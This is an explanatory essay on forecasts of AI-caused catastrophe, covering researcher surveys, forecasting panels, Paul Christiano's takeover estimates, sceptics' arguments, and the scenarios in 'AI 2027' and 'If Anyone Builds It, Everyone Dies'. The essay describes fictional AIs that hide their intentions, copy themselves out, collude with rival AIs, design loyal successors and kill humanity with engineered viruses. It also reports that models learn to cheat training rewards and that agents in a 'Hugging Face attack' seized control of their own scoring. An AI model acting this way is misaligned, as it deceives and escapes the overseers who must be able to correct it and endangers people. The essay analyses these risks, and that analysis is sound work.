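Models, experiments and incidents can each test a step or two of the claim, but estimating the probability of the whole claim requires judgement. Published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from about one in a thousand to near certainty, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

### What AI researchers expect

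AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, inviting people who have published in leading machine-learning conferences and journals. Many of the questions are about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median of 299 researchers thought there was about an even chance that this was broadly correct, the same answer as in 2016 and 2022. When asked for direct forecasts, the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10% after two years and 60%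 after thirty.

The shortest period in these questions was two years, so the answers suggest a chance below 10% for a takeoff lasting months. But that period begins only once machines already beat people at everything. Bostrom measures takeoff from roughly human level, which is earlier, so part of a hard takeoff could be over before the AI Impacts period begins.

The fourth survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, had risen from 5% to 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

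| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 10% |

Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. In 2023, however, researchers' median estimate for loss of control was twice their median estimate for all causes involving AI. Different researchers answered each question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

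The wording of the question changes the dates even more. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Machines that meet the first definition can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so they could presumably do every job. According to the survey paper, it is unclear why the gap is so large.

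Survey results also depend on who is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts thinks its own sample has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a median of about 50% on nearly the same question among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject.

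Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the 2023 questions and the influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with a median of 10%, since a person can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about a more likely one.

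None of these surveys included a question about forced uploading or the use of people as raw material. Doing either to all of humanity would presumably count as extinction or disempowerment, so a consistent researcher would rate it no more likely than that broader outcome. The surveys provide no evidence of how much less likely it should be.

### A panel with a record to check

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that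 such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

The next round, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included a question about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. The results appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article:

| Catastrophe by | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
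|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

Both groups' estimates roughly doubled when the institute told them to assume rapid AI progress. Both groups therefore think that speed adds danger, but even then the experts' estimate for 2100 was only about 10%.

These numbers are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts because the two questions cover different outcomes. If an AI released a virus that killed a billion people, the panel's question would cover it, but AI Impacts' question would do so only if humanity never recovered. Only AI Impacts' question would cover an AI that ruled permanently without killing anyone. Broader definitions produce much higher figures. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT panel of 272 experts who counted losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe and judged 18 of 24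 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause one by 2030.

Short-range questions test the forecasters' accuracy, and on one of them they were too cautious. METR measures the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. That length was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3.1 hours. More than four-fifths of the expected rise had happened with over seven months left in the year.

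One success or failure of this kind is weak evidence about extinction by 2100. Superforecasters have a better claim to good general judgement, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) bases that claim on their answers to geopolitical questions over several years, and nobody has a record of forecasting what happens after machines overtake people.

Readers can also misunderstand what the panel was asked. For an earlier question about rapid progress by 2030, the institute reported 23% as the experts' probability of that scenario. Critics in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose it as the best match, and the institute corrected the wording.

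People can still disagree widely about AI risk after thinking about it carefully. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, so an average of the two figures would not represent either group's view.

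### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano was for years the leading advocate of a gradual takeoff. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave his reasons that November in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking for himself.

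He gave Patel about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if they go full speed without precautions. Only the 10% figure allows for some slowing, so dividing it by the one-third would not give his chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists. In the lectures, Christiano called a takeover "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can.

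He defines a takeover as AI systems running the world in pursuit of their own goals, when trying to stop them would be as hopeless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, though he would consider a takeover a disaster even if nobody did. His warning therefore concerns the second and third steps of the claim, and he does not forecast that an AI would consume or upload people. He also said that no model or set of past cases can provide a number, and that his own numbers are subjective opinions.

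He came to expect faster progress after METR found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled and after AI produced a surge of mathematical results in October, which he thought surpassed the previous decade of advances. He argued that machine learning is a lot like mathematics and could have a similar surge (BetaKit, 2026). He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but companies are also investing far more in automating it. He saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years.

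He expects problems with models' goals because training rewards high scores, which models learn to get by cheating. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely. He thinks no current method has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence.

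Christiano thinks poor security could make it impossible to stop when a system looks dangerous. If a company finds signs of misalignment in a very powerful model and delays its release, China or some other rival could steal the model and continue from the same point, perhaps with less caution. The company would then have to resume or let the rival get ahead. Stolen training methods could have the same effect more slowly.

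*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano thinks adequate security could take six to twelve months to build, and he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until it is in place. He is calling for more immediate action than Chan and colleagues, who in September suggested preparing for a pause, and he admitted that few people share his view.

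It is unclear whether Christiano has abandoned the gradual view. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that, apart from its timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one Christiano would have described in 2016. Christiano says his clearest error was to expect slower progress. But his economic test points to a larger change in his view. No four-year doubling of world output is under way, so if a superintelligence arrived within a year and then doubled the economy in a single year, that would be a fast takeoff by his definition.

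Mowshowitz also expects many people to doubt one step in the argument, that an incident like the Hugging Face attack could grow until nobody could reverse it. A system that seized control of its own scoring might have no reason to go further, or people might notice in time. Christiano's argument requires at least some systems to keep going, and the Hugging Face attack did not show whether they would.

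### Reasons to expect slower change

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected suggestions that GPT-6 Astra was already a general intelligence. If they are right, today's methods may stall well before a takeoff. Their objections are weaker against a later takeoff that uses another method, particularly if language models help researchers find it.

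In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that programs can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at making further changes. He denies that this demonstrates a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The best available calculations also show no such acceleration yet, though they do not rule it out soon.

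The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a different view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades because factories had to reorganise around it. They argue that hospitals, banks and courts will also adopt AI slowly, and that people will keep control by deciding what it may do. The argument is strong when applied to the economy, but weaker for a system that gains its power inside an AI company or by breaking into computers, since neither route requires anyone to adopt it.

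Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, from June 2026, describes limits on the speed of AI research itself. Researchers have to compete with paying customers for scarce chips, and some jobs are hard to automate, such as negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

The same article reports that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, spent months cutting the training time of a small chatbot to just over two hours. He then gave the job to an AI agent, which cut it to 1 hour 39 minutes in a week by making ordinary changes he had missed. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that an AI will be able to create its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Even if he is right, chip supplies could keep the resulting growth well short of a hard takeoff.

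Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a small October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by Cybernews. In the survey, 26% thought AI could already improve itself recursively, while 35% thought this would take between three and 25 years. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

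### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its story, an American company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027, then finds evidence that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only months behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it and wins the government's trust with excellent advice. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace that secretly serves them both, and robots build factories across the world. By 2030 the remaining people are in the AI's way, so it infects nearly everyone with dormant engineered viruses and activates them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the results. The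 AI then covers the Earth with laboratories and data centres, where humanlike creatures it has bred sit and approve of its work.

This story contains all four steps of the claim, although the AI kills people to clear them away, not to harvest their atoms. The AI sensibly waits until robots can replace human workers, but the story gives the robots only two or three years to reach that point, which is quick by Binder's estimates. The scanning is harder to believe. Brain tissue starts to decay soon after death, so robots would have to preserve billions of brains within hours, and scanning them would then need an enormous industry.

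In the other ending, the committee slows down and OpenBrain builds an AI that accepts human control. Scott Alexander, a co-author, expects a small group of technology executives and American officials to hold power in that world. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he also told readers to treat the timing as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. The lead author's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and other team members had later medians.

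The pseudonymous critic titotal attacked the models behind those dates. In one version, the length of task that AI can handle keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the projected task length becomes infinite after 50 months, whether AI starts with tasks of one second or one hour. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the chosen curve and very little on what AI can do now.

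The AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. By August 2026, its dates had moved slightly earlier again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the November update, subtitled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

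*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows other forecasters moving in the same directions. Of those it tracks, nearly all who changed their predicted dates in 2025 moved them later, and all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. They were reacting to the same new models and to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

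### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. As International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarises their argument, developers grow neural networks instead of designing them, so they can't inspect what the system plans to do, and the goals they train into it will no longer be the ones that matter once it can rewrite itself. Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in the same article, is far less certain. He called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

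The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which a company runs on a vast number of chips to work on unsolved mathematical problems. Sable hides its intentions, copies itself to outside computers, and gathers money and human helpers. It still needs people, so it releases a virus that gives survivors cancer. People give it more computing power in the hope of getting treatments, and they build robots to replace lost workers. Sable eventually becomes superintelligent and turns the Earth and other planets into factories, computers and space probes.

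Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its argument that people get only one attempt depends on a sudden takeoff, which the authors barely defend. If AI improved gradually, people could learn from weaker systems. Max Harms, a colleague of the authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the argument does not require a sudden jump. At some point AI goes from being unable to kill everyone to being able to, and methods tested before that point have to work after it. Harms is right that the danger does not depend on a sudden takeoff. But with slower change, the last safe systems would be more like the first dangerous ones, so the earlier tests would be more informative.

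Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog, found the Sable story needlessly dramatic because it starts with a sudden gain from a new technique. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events would unfold this way. They compare humanity to a beginner who plays a strong chess program and can predict the loss but not the moves. The comparison assumes much of what is in dispute. Chess players know from past games that the program wins, and both sides start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with all the power stations, factories and armies.

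### Why a detailed story feels likely

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's average was about three times as high, even though the second outcome is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe. The mention of lost control may have had the same effect on AI Impacts' respondents.

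Details such as Sable's virus in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Agent-4's chemical spray in *AI 2027* can make a scenario seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. But showing that one particular virus could not work does little to refute the broader claim that AI could be dangerous, because it could still be dangerous in ways nobody has written down.

Writing a scenario forces people to connect their beliefs. Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *50* (2026) that the team wrote it because few good scenarios followed events all the way through. A vague warning can leave out how the AI gets electricity after people die, or why a government that suspects its AI would keep using it. A scenario's writers have to explain these things, and readers can then dispute the explanations. The dates also make the scenario testable in a way that "within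 a century or so" is not. If AI has not automated AI research by the end of 2027, the race ending's timetable will have been wrong, though its account of how people might lose control could still be right about a later year.
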